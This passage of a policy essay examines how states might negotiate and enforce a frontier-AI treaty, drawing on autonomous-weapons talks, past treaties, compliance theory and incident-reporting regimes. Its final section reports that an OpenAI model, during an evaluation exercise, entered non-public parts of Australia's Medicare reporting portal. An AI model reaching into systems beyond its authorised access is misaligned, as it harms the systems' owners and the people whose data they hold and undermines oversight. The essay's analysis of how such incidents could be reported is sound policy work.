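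Supporters then went to the General Assembly to show how many states backed them. The resolution on autonomous weapons won 152 votes in 2023 and 166 in 2024, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* (Podar, 2024). In December 2025 the vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Belarus, Burundi, North Korea, Israel, Russia and the United States as voting against and China as abstaining. India had voted against the 2023 draft in the Assembly's disarmament committee, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, but did not vote against the resolution in 2025. The United States had not opposed the 2023 or 2024 drafts but voted against the resolution in 2025.

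These majorities were less decisive than they look, because the texts called for little. The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, called on the parties to the weapons convention to complete a set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". Far fewer governments were ready to begin negotiating. In September 2025 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 42 states that said they would negotiate on the existing draft. A year later 76 countries supported opening negotiations on binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch figures in Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*. In October 2026 the disarmament committee passed a stronger resolution, which the International Committee of the Red Cross described as a call by 163 states to negotiate.

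A group of government experts spent three years on the draft, a "rolling text" that their Dutch chair revised as positions changed. All 128 parties accepted a version on 5 September 2026, as Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported, but only after heavy cuts. On the last day, the American and Russian delegations pressed for changes for about 15 hours, according to The Insider's *США и Россия исключили из проекта правил для ИИ-оружия обязательную проверку цели*, which relays The Washington Post. Each had brought around ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as other delegations. The two delegations got two provisions removed: a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike, and wording that systems must work predictably and reliably. Politis adds that references to design and development were also cut. The accepted text still treats human judgement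 and control as necessary for complying with the laws of war.

The cuts did not secure a mandate. The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules, and around 100 states supported such rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The fullest account of what followed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Løvold (2026), who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty. By Thursday evening, delegates had marked every operative part of the main proposal as disputed. By Friday afternoon, they were discussing a "framework protocol". Nobody could explain the term, since the convention is already a framework with five protocols.

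Overnight, the majority made concessions, hoping to keep Russia and the United States on board. The protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. Under the draft at about 2 a.m., states would still negotiate prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

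The agreed mandate runs for two years. The experts may develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty remained possible. Nobody has ruled one out, but the parties, including the same objectors, would have to agree on it by consensus in 2028. A protocol would then take effect six months after its twentieth ratification.

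Russia bears most of the responsibility for the November outcome. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of The Guardian's reporting, cites diplomats involved in the talks who said that Russia deliberately obstructed them, while the American delegates looked for wording that everyone could accept. But the United States and Israel also opposed binding rules. Because Russia refused publicly, neither had to show how far it would have gone to stop a mandate alone. Accounts of other governments' positions conflict. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye as preferring a non-binding text, but also reports that European and NATO states supported a protocol or were open to one. Perhaps several of them would have accepted a protocol without wanting it.

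A consensus forum for frontier AI would put the leading developers' governments in the same position. Development could continue during the talks, so those governments would lose very little from delay. Delay would make a rule considerably harder to achieve for the governments seeking one, because the technology would be in wider use and have more defenders by the time anyone reached agreement.

### Four treaties that states did adopt

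A majority of states can adopt a treaty even when others refuse to take part, as happened with the Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted to convene a conference that could decide by vote. All the nuclear-armed states stayed away, and in July 2017 the conference adopted a complete ban by 122 votes to 1. The treaty entered into force in January 2021 and had 74 parties by October 2025, according to the United Nations. None of them is a nuclear-armed state. The treaty's supporters did not expect those states to sign quickly, but wanted to make nuclear weapons less legitimate. The treaty has given them a permanent legal text and regular meetings, but it has not led any state to give up a warhead.

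The UN Convention against Cybercrime, proposed by Russia, took longer. In December 2019 the Assembly created a negotiating committee by 79 votes to 60. The United States and the European Union opposed this but joined the negotiations, since otherwise others would have written the text without them. The committee had to seek consensus but could decide by a two-thirds vote if that failed. In its final session in August 2024, it voted down Iranian attempts to delete human rights safeguards, then approved the whole text by consensus. The Assembly adopted the convention that December without a vote.

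The European Union and more than 60 states, including China, Russia and the United Kingdom, signed the convention when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States did not sign, although American companies hold much of the electronic evidence that the convention is meant to help police obtain. The convention needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. Wide membership is not the only measure of its quality, since human rights groups and technology companies object that it could help governments pursue critics abroad. The useful part for an AI treaty is the decision rule, under which negotiators sought consensus but could hold a vote. The possibility of a vote discouraged any single state from holding out, and the search for consensus gave reluctant states a reason to stay in the talks.

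The WHO Pandemic Agreement stalled despite broad support. Members of the World Health Organization began the process in December 2021 and adopted the agreement in May 2025, after the United States had left the talks. They postponed the hardest part of the negotiation, an annex under which countries would share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens and receive vaccines and medicines in return. The agreement cannot open for signature until members adopt the annex, which was due in May 2026 and remains unfinished.

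Frontier AI involves a similar bargain, in which developing countries want computing power and access to models in exchange for accepting rules. Negotiators could postpone the question of access, but the pandemic agreement suggests that they should not make the rest of a treaty depend on resolving it. Developing countries would reasonably object that richer countries would have little incentive to return to that question once a separate safety text was in force.

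The Council of Europe's AI convention is the closest precedent in subject matter. The Council's 46 member states negotiated it with outside governments, including the United States, Canada and Japan but not China. The members adopted the convention in May 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed it the day it opened for signature that September. It takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. Too few had done so by the end of 2025.

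Its drafters won those signatures by making the convention flexible. The convention requires parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. For private companies, each party can either apply the convention's rules or take other suitable measures. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts most research on systems not yet in use. The research exemption would be a serious gap in a treaty on frontier AI, since several of the 2026 incidents happened during tests.

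### A framework first, limits later

The ozone treaties are the standard example of a framework convention followed by a protocol. Work began under the UN Environment Programme in 1981, but governments could not agree on controls for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 therefore committed them only to cooperate on research, monitoring and sharing information. They also agreed to keep working on a protocol.

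Two months later, British scientists published their discovery of a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol, adopted in September 1987, committed its parties to halve consumption of the main CFCs within about a decade. It entered into force on 1 January 1989, backed by restrictions on trade with states that had not joined.

The protocol also addresses the amendment problem that any compute threshold would face. By a two-thirds vote, its parties can tighten the controls on chemicals already listed, and the change binds every party without new ratification. The original rule also required this majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so small states could not outvote the large users. In 1990 the parties used this procedure to replace the planned cut in CFCs with a full phase-out by 2000. An AI treaty could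 let its parties revise thresholds or the list of tests by a similar vote, although governments may hesitate to give a majority that power over an industry they consider strategic.

The ozone case was also easier in important respects. Only a small number of chemical companies made CFCs, substitutes were within reach, and by 1986 both the US government and DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits. Frontier AI has no substitute that offers the same benefits without the risk, and the US government opposes global limits. The 1992 climate convention used the framework route without the advantages of the ozone case, and its Kyoto Protocol took five years to adopt and another seven to enter into force.

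The harder problem is how long treaties take. Even the successful effort to limit CFCs took more than seven years to get from its first mandate to binding limits. At the same speed, an AI process that began in January 2027 would produce its first binding limits in the second half of 2034. Counting back the same length of time from the end of 2026 gives 2019, when the best-known language model was GPT-2, which struggled to stay on topic for a page. Negotiators then would have had little chance of writing sensible limits for the agents of 2026.

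The framework route is still useful if the framework has practical effects from the start. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments adopted a convention on notifying each other of nuclear accidents in only five months. The convention was narrow, and a disaster had just shown why they needed it. States can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. An AI framework that set up incident reporting on signature would give governments a reporting system to use during the years of argument over limits. A framework that provided only for further talks would add little to the existing Global Dialogue.

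### Whether the details must come first

Sceptics say that it is too early to negotiate, because nobody knows which chips to track, which capabilities to measure or where to set a limit. Some advocates of a treaty against unsafe superintelligence reply that governments start from a shared aim and settle such details during negotiations, as they do in trade talks, where each side arrives with industries to protect and learns the other's limits as it goes. Nuclear arms control developed this way over decades, one agreement at a time, out of a common wish to avoid nuclear war. These advocates blame the vagueness of the pandemic agreement on the lack of such an aim. They also consider it premature to say that the United States or China would never agree, because neither has had to state its terms in a negotiation.

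The November conference supports part of this argument. Russia refused to negotiate even though the experts had agreed on elements of an instrument two months earlier, so missing details were not the obstacle. But the argument relies heavily on a shared aim, which is in dispute for frontier AI. The US government may well want to avoid a catastrophe, but it rejects global control as the means and treats winning the race as an aim in itself. Even the United States and the Soviet Union, which shared the aim of avoiding nuclear war, did not conclude their first treaty limiting nuclear tests until 1963.

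Some details determine whether states can agree at all. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, but not underground, because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections to detect hidden explosions. A government considering whether to stop an AI training run will ask early how it would know that its rival had stopped too. If nobody has an answer, the talks will probably produce a narrower treaty. Work on verification should therefore begin before the negotiation, while thresholds and definitions can be left until it starts.

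### Starting without the major powers

Campaigners such as Løvold argue that states that want rules on autonomous weapons must now pursue them outside Geneva. Governments that want binding rules on frontier AI will have to decide whether to do the same. Judging by the landmine and nuclear weapon bans, a coalition of middle powers could probably agree on a text in a year or two, and would not need to dilute it for a government that does not intend to join.

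An early treaty can influence states that don't join it. The United States never joined the landmine ban, but in 2014 it pledged not to use landmines outside the Korean Peninsula. A later administration withdrew that pledge in 2020. A more sympathetic government can also join the existing treaty later, and the parties can correct its mistakes while the stakes are lower.

The objection to adopting a treaty without the major powers is that it would leave out the states where frontier AI developers are based. No party to the nuclear ban treaty had nuclear weapons when it joined. If Finland, Kenya and Singapore agreed to license frontier training runs, they would likewise have almost none to regulate at home, and the states that do could stay out permanently. The major powers might also dislike a text that others had written and insist on starting again. Norms can also weaken when security worsens.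 By late 2025, several parties to the landmine ban were reportedly preparing to leave it.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is limited because AI models, unlike warheads, are sold to customers in other countries. A government can set conditions for products sold in its own market even if it has no jurisdiction over the laboratory that developed them. The coalition's influence would depend mainly on the size of its market, so the European Union's participation would matter more than that of many smaller states together.

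The case for starting early also depends on the treaty's subject. Governments that exchange incident reports learn something useful even if only thirty take part, and companies based elsewhere may cause many of the incidents they report. But a limit on training does not slow frontier development if the only states that adopt it have no frontier developers.

A treaty's drafters have to decide how many ratifications it needs to enter into force, and from which states. The Montreal Protocol needed eleven, from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals. AI computing power is so concentrated in the United States and China that an equivalent clause based on it would give whichever of them has more a veto over the treaty's entry into force. A low number with no such condition would let willing states start without the others. But those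 states may hesitate to accept burdensome limits while their competitors accept none, so the drafters could bring the reporting duties into force at once and delay any limits until the major developers' governments have joined.

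## Why states keep agreements and what enforcement adds

No world police force exists to stop a state from breaking a treaty it has joined. Scholars have two main accounts of why states keep their agreements. In the management account, most breaches are good-faith failures that help and better information can fix. In the enforcement account, states keep easy promises without much pressure but need the threat of punishment to keep hard ones. The dispute matters for frontier AI because the United States and China could veto any UN sanctions against themselves.

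### Breaches without bad intentions

Chayes and Chayes make the classic case for the management account in *On Compliance* (1993). They concede that nobody can measure how well states comply with treaties in general. For example, it is unclear how to score Iraq, which invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. They therefore adopt the working assumption that states generally tend to comply, and defend it as the more useful assumption for improving compliance.

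It is plausible that states tend to keep their agreements. Officials have little time to reassess every obligation, so they usually follow the existing rule. Their government chose to join the treaty and often helped write it, so the text should roughly fit its interests. Most officials also believe that states ought to obey treaties, so a colleague who proposes an open violation will have a hard time persuading them.

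If so, most breaches must have causes other than a decision to cheat, and one of these is ambiguous language. In the 1980s the United States wanted to develop missile defences in space, but the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 prohibited testing their "components". A legal unit in the Defense Department reviewed each planned test against detailed internal rules and concluded that the items tested were not components. The rules were secret, and the Soviet Union had not approved them. An AI treaty could easily lead to the same problem if developers used their own unpublished criteria to decide whether an incident was "serious".

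States also fail to comply because they lack the capacity. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption of CFCs. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without technical help. Rich countries have this problem too. Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme drew on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, whose governments presumably had some of the strongest export controls in the world. Chayes and Chayes add that large changes take time, so a state may look non-compliant halfway through a reform it intends to finish.

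They therefore recommend clearer rules, ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and transparency about what each party is doing. They consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. They also do not expect perfect compliance. Most American drivers exceed the speed limit a little, and the police tolerate it as long as the roads remain reasonably safe. A treaty can likewise survive some violations, although the acceptable number depends on what is at stake.

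The management account's best example is a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty required such radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory, but this one was about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The United States raised the matter for years without seriously considering leaving the treaty, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. But the United States had also applied pressure by making progress on future arms agreements depend on resolving the issue, which weakens the case as support for that account.

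### Easy promises and the selection problem

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, replied that high compliance may only show that treaties require little. They call a treaty "deep" if it requires states to act very differently than they would without it. Most treaties are shallow, so states gain little by breaking them and seldom need the threat of punishment to comply.

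To explain the error, they imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals harms school orchestras. She finds that orchestras in the district with fewer rehearsals play no more wrong notes at concerts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But those orchestras may simply have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose their treaties, and few will spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

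States tend to join treaties they already mean to keep, which is known as the selection problem. Suppose ten governments ratify a treaty on reporting AI incidents, and eight of them already require such reports at home. Compliance would be at least 80% on the first day, even if the treaty had changed nothing. A study comparing those ten states with other states would find much more reporting among the members and might wrongly credit the treaty. The Paris Call's promise on independent evaluation has the same weakness because it lets developers keep to their existing practices.

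Downs and colleagues find shallow commitments even in famous agreements. SALT II, the second US–Soviet strategic arms agreement, reduced the number of launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. They also cite economists who concluded that the Montreal Protocol mostly recorded cuts in CFCs that the polluting countries were already willing to make. That judgement probably fits the protocol's original target of halving consumption better than the full phase-out that followed.

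Some states deliberately cheated on treaties that did demand a lot. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships, and all the main parties broke it. Two American aircraft carriers came to nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced. Neither ambiguity nor a shortage of skilled officials explains these violations. The management account also fails to explain how well states complied with the Gothenburg Protocol of 1999, a European agreement on air pollution. The protocol's text was clear and its parties had adequate time, but governments with more political capacity did not comply better.

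Both camps cite as evidence the treaty rules on oil pollution from tankers, which the International Maritime Organization, a UN agency, administers. From 1954 the rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit because inspectors could rarely catch a ship in the act. In 1978 governments began to require separate tanks for ballast water to keep it from mixing with oil. The tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space, but compliance became almost perfect. An inspector in port could see whether a ship had the tanks, which supports the management account's emphasis on transparency. The port could also detain a ship without them, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day.

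I think enforcement in shipping needs both rules that inspectors can check and a reason for shipowners to care about the result. For frontier AI, a rule requiring a particular safeguard in a data centre might likewise be easier to enforce than a rule about how developers use their models.

### Reputation

A state that breaks a treaty may also lose the trust of governments that the breach did not harm. This loss of reputation is central to the legal scholar Andrew Guzman's *How International Law Works* (2008), which explains compliance by reciprocity, retaliation and reputation. Reciprocity means that the other parties stop meeting their own obligations, and retaliation means that they punish the violator at some loss to themselves. Reputation is other states' estimate of how likely a government is to keep its word. When that estimate falls, future partners demand more safeguards, offer less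 in return or refuse to deal. A government may therefore keep an inconvenient promise so that other states will trust its later ones.

Other states can use reputation to enforce a treaty with very little effort, since they only have to adjust their expectations of a state that breaks it. But they must first learn of the breach and regard it as unjustified. Xinyuan Dai, a political scientist, notes that, in the standard theory, international institutions supply the information on compliance that makes reciprocity and reputation possible. A public incident register could supply this information for AI, provided that someone checked whether it was complete.

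The theory has weak points. Guzman himself accepted that reputation has the least effect where the stakes are highest, as in decisions about war. A bad reputation in one field may not spread to others, since a government that ignores fishing quotas may still be a reliable partner on air safety. Some governments also care little about being seen as cooperative. The United States apparently judged the loss of goodwill acceptable when it decided to leave dozens of international organisations and agreements. Other governments will consider these withdrawals when deciding whether to rely on an American promise, even though leaving a treaty lawfully is not a breach.

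### Detection and punishment in one model

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how detection and punishment work together. In each round, each of two states does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. Each should cheat if they play only once, but if they play repeatedly, a state has to weigh the gain from cheating now against the loss of cooperation later.

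Suppose two states agree to restrain some dangerous kind of AI development. In each period, a state gets $R$ if both keep the agreement and $T$ if it cheats while the other cooperates. After $k$ periods, the other state detects the cheating and the agreement collapses for good. From then on the cheater gets $P$ per period, minus a sanction $S$, which can include a lasting loss of reputation. A state gives the next period a weight of $d$ relative to the present one, where $d$ is between 0 and 1 and is high for a patient government.

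A state that always keeps the agreement gets $R + dR + d^2R + \dots$, which adds up to $R/(1-d)$. A state that cheats gets $T$ for $k$ periods and $P-S$ in every later period, for a total of

$$\frac{T(1-d^k) + d^k(P-S)}{1-d}.$$

Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by $1-d$ gives

$$R \ge T - d^k(T-P+S),$$

and rearranging gives the condition for cooperation:

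$$d^k \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P+S}.$$

The numerator is the extra gain from each period of undetected cheating, and the denominator is how much the cheater loses per period once the other state responds. With $T=5$, $R=3$ and $P=1$, the lowest values of $d$ at which cooperation holds are as follows.

| Periods before detection ($k$) | No sanction ($S=0$) | Sanction of 4 per period ($S=4$) |
|---|---|---|
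| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

Faster detection and heavier sanctions both make the same condition easier to meet. If detection takes four periods, a sanction of 4 lowers the required $d$ from 0.84 to 0.71. Detecting the breach in two periods also lowers it to 0.71, without any sanction. With other numbers the two effects may differ in size, but faster detection would still reduce the sanction needed.

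Sanctions cannot easily make up for very slow detection. For a government with $d=0.8$, no sanction is needed if the other state detects cheating within three periods. The necessary sanction is about 0.9 per period if detection takes four periods, 7.9 if it takes eight and 25 if it takes twelve. Few coalitions could impose a sanction of 25 on a large economy, so an AI treaty would have to rely heavily on fast detection.

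The model also helps settle part of the argument between the two camps. Downs and colleagues quote Chayes and Chayes as arguing that a high chance of discovery deters violations even without sanctions, because it reduces the expected benefit of cheating. The first column of the table supports this, but only because the other state stops cooperating when it discovers the breach. If it did nothing, the cheater would keep collecting $T$. This happened under the Washington Naval Treaty, when American officials knew or suspected that Japan was breaking the rules but domestic politics prevented an effective response. In practice, then, $k$ has to include the time governments take to agree on a response.

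Downs and colleagues used a similar model to show why deeper agreements need more punishment. They imagined two countries with tariffs of 100% and a $d$ of 0.95. To sustain a treaty that cut tariffs by 5%, each country had to threaten two periods of retaliation. Even a threat of permanent retaliation could not sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grew faster than the benefits of the treaty. These figures depend on assumptions about how much each country values protection, so they can't be used to decide how deep an AI treaty should be. But they show that a limit on AI training could fail under penalties that are enough to sustain a reporting duty.

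Real governments face complications that the model leaves out. They may accuse an innocent state by mistake. A permanent collapse also hurts the state that carries out the threat, so that state may prefer to forgive the cheater and start again. The value of $d$ can also change, because a government that expects AI to decide the balance of power within a few years has less reason to care about cooperation after that.

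### When one breach brings a lasting lead

The condition for cooperation assumes that the gain from cheating ends when the agreement collapses. That is reasonable for tariffs, because the other country can remove the advantage by raising its tariffs too. It may be wrong for frontier AI. A state that secretly trained a much more capable model could use it to speed up its research and stay ahead after others found out.

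If the breach gives the cheater a lasting advantage worth $L$ in each later period, its payoff after detection rises from $P-S$ to $P+L-S$. When that is at least $R$, a government gains by cheating however patient it is. With the same numbers and no sanction, a lead worth 2 per period is enough. A sanction of 4 raises the required lead to 6, but a state with a large technological advantage may also be better able to resist sanctions.

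How often AI would produce such a lead is uncertain. The small gap between the best American and Chinese models in March 2026 suggests that competitors can quickly match ordinary advances. They might take longer to match an advance that let AI systems do most of the work of building their successors. A government could be tempted by the chance of a lasting lead even if it were not certain of getting one.

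If breaching a treaty could give a state a lasting lead, inspectors have to find the breach before the state gains that lead. According to Chayes and Chayes, American officials applied a similar standard to arms control in the late 1970s, when they considered verification adequate if the United States could identify significant attempts at evasion in time to respond effectively. For AI, that would mean detecting a prohibited training run while it was still under way. The requirement is much less strict for a reporting treaty, because a state that hides an incident rarely gains a permanent advantage.

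### The 2022 meta-analysis

The broadest statistical evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). Hoffman recounted in Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records. They found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties and combined the results of the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis.

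The treaties covered the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Only those on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice associated with better results in the other five fields. Mechanisms for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. This fits poorly with the management account and supports the conclusion of *Beyond Pledge and Review*, a study of the Paris climate agreement, that review alone gives states little incentive to make significant policy changes.

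Mathieu Poirier, a co-author of the meta-analysis, described enforcement to Nautilus as the possibility of a specific sanction or consequence from a court, committee or other legal authority. Expelling a state from a treaty body would count. The research plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, had also listed "naming and shaming" as an example of enforcement. A treaty that authorises a committee to declare a state in breach could therefore count as having enforcement under one definition but not the other.

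Two other findings are relevant to any UN-hosted treaty. Treaties negotiated through UN agencies had no measurable effects, unlike those negotiated through economic organisations such as the World Trade Organization, and larger negotiating forums tended to produce weaker results. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiators dilute the text to satisfy more governments, much as they did in the autonomous weapons talks. But economic organisations mostly negotiate economic treaties, which generally did better, so the effect of the forum is hard to separate from the effect of the subject.

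The meta-analysis covered only effects that researchers had managed to count. Wars and nuclear tests that a treaty prevented are hard to count, so a treaty without a measurable effect may still have had one. The meta-analysis also converted results to Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its statistical uncertainty. This makes studies of child labour and air pollution comparable, but a large study of a small effect can score as highly as a small study of a large one. The results are therefore better evidence of whether treaties had detectable effects than of how large those effects were.

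Selection also remains a problem. Poirier and Hoffman report larger effects in studies that measured from a treaty's signing than in those that measured from ratification or entry into force. They suggest that negotiating and signing may themselves change how governments behave, but governments may instead sign when they have already decided to change. Selection can also make a treaty look harmful. The Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with increases in child labour, and Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

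The finding on enforcement has the same weakness, because governments do not add penalties to treaties at random. They may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. Or they may insist on penalties where they most expect cheating, which would make it look less effective. The meta-analysis is a good reason for drafters of an AI treaty to consider penalties, but it cannot show how much compliance a given penalty would add.

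## Reporting AI incidents across borders

An agreement on reporting AI incidents would require governments to tell each other when an AI system causes serious harm or escapes its authorised limits. Three UN-linked organisations already run comparable systems for nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks and air crashes. The incidents of 2026 give some idea of what an AI reporting system would have to handle.

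### The parts of a reporting agreement

The trigger, which defines the incidents that must be reported, is the hardest part to write. If only deaths and physical damage count, governments will never hear of near misses, which usually give warning with the least harm. But officials will receive thousands of reports and read few of them if every odd test result counts.

A report of an AI incident would normally go from a company to its own government, and from there to other governments or an international organisation. It can be delayed or stopped at either step. A reporting deadline is also of little use unless the treaty specifies when the period begins, because an event, its discovery and an official judgement that it was serious may be weeks apart.

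Drafters then have to decide who may read the report, since attackers can learn from an accurate account of a break-in how to repeat it. They also have to choose an investigator, who should not be the developer but will need the developer's logs. Finally, they have to specify what the recipient must do in return, such as reply, and whether a prosecutor may use the report against the company that filed it.

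### Nuclear accidents

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after radiation alarms had gone off that morning at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away. On 14 May Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, proposed an international warning system. Government experts drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in Vienna between 21 July and 15 August. The IAEA's members adopted it on 26 September, and it entered into force a month later.

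The disaster explains only part of this speed. The IAEA had published guidelines on reporting such accidents in 1985, so the experts already had a text to work from. The Soviet Union, which might otherwise have resisted, wanted to repair its reputation. The convention also did not limit any state's reactors, and it needed only three states' consent to take effect.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident leaves much to the discretion of the state where the accident happens. That state must notify others "forthwith", but the convention sets no deadline in hours. The duty applies only if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" for another country, a phrase the convention does not define. It does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear-weapon states said they would report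 them voluntarily. A state can also supply information in confidence, and the IAEA has no right under the convention to inspect the site.

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel. No government reported an accident. Olivier Masson and colleagues later traced the release to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant, but Russia denied that anything had happened there. The concentrations in Europe were too low to harm health, so even a state that knew the source could have argued that it had no duty to notify anyone. Europeans at least had instruments to detect the cloud, whereas few governments could tell from their own records that an intruder in a computer system was a particular company's AI agent.

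### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations of the World Health Organization (WHO) set precise deadlines for reporting. The current version, adopted in 2005, followed China's slow reporting of SARS, a respiratory disease that appeared there in late 2002. National authorities must assess an urgent event within 48 hours of hearing about it. If the event meets the test for notification, they have another 24 hours to inform WHO.

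The test is a flow chart with four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

An event is notifiable if two of the answers are yes. A single case of certain diseases, including smallpox and SARS, is notifiable whatever the answers. WHO may also ask a state to verify information from other sources, such as news reports, and the state must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours.

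Outbreak reporting became faster between 1996 and 2009. *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan et al., 2010) studied outbreaks that WHO had verified in that period and found that the timeliness of discovery improved by about 7% a year and that of public communication by about 6%. But the revised International Health Regulations took effect only in 2007, so better laboratories and the internet probably account for most of the improvement.

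COVID-19 showed that the time limits do not guarantee prompt reporting. WHO's office in China learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the city health commission's website. It asked the Chinese government for information the next day and received it on 3 January, about a day late. A Shanghai team published the virus's genome on 11 January, roughly a week after Chinese laboratories first sequenced it. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO's members had requested, concluded in 2021 that the regulations hindered rapid action more than they helped it.

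States also have a good reason to delay reporting incidents. South Africa reported the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within days the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union had restricted travel from southern Africa. The regulations prohibit states from restricting travel more than is needed to protect health, but South Africa had no practical remedy. If a country reported an AI incident promptly, its developers might likewise lose foreign customers while more secretive competitors kept theirs.

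WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024. The amendments created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help states carry out their duties. They entered into force in September 2025, but not for the United States, which had rejected them. They kept the 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO and added no penalty for missing it.

### Air accidents

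Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation covers what happens after the first report. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, maintains the annex. The country where an aircraft crashes must notify the countries that registered, operated, designed and built it, and it leads the investigation. Each of those countries may send a representative, who can visit the wreckage and see the evidence. A preliminary report is due within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible.

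Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent future accidents. The annex separates the investigation from any proceedings to assign blame or liability, and restricts the release of cockpit recordings and witness statements. A pilot who fears prison has reason to hide a mistake, and other crews may then repeat it. Courts can still punish negligence, but prosecutors are expected to gather their own evidence.

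Having one state lead the inquiry works badly when that state caused the crash. Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Because the crash happened there, Iran led the inquiry into its own armed forces, and Canada and Ukraine criticised the result as incomplete. With AI, this conflict of interest is a greater danger on the developer's side, because the developer holds the instructions, the model and the record of what the agent did before and after it entered another country's systems. That country may have only its own server logs.

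### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Medicare is the country's public health insurance scheme. The model was taking part in an internal training and evaluation exercise, and OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Australia's prime minister disclosed the incident on 23 September, at least 85 days after it happened.

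Those 85 days include both the time OpenAI took to notice the access and the time it then took to tell the Australian government. EconoTimes does not give a date for either event. A reporting deadline would affect only the second delay, while shortening the first requires better monitoring inside the company.

Applied to AI, the health regulations' limits would give authorities three days from hearing of an event to send an international notification. If OpenAI had told the US government as soon as it discovered the access, and Australia had heard nothing until 23 September, the notification would have been on time only if the discovery came on 20 September or later. If the discovery came on 1 September, for example, the deadline would have been 4 September, 19 days before the prime minister spoke. Australian officials may have known before his disclosure.

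This calculation also depends on the company telling its government promptly. The regulations bind states, so the US government's deadlines would not start to run until it had the information. If OpenAI had kept the discovery to itself for two months, the United States could have met every deadline while Australia heard nothing during that time.

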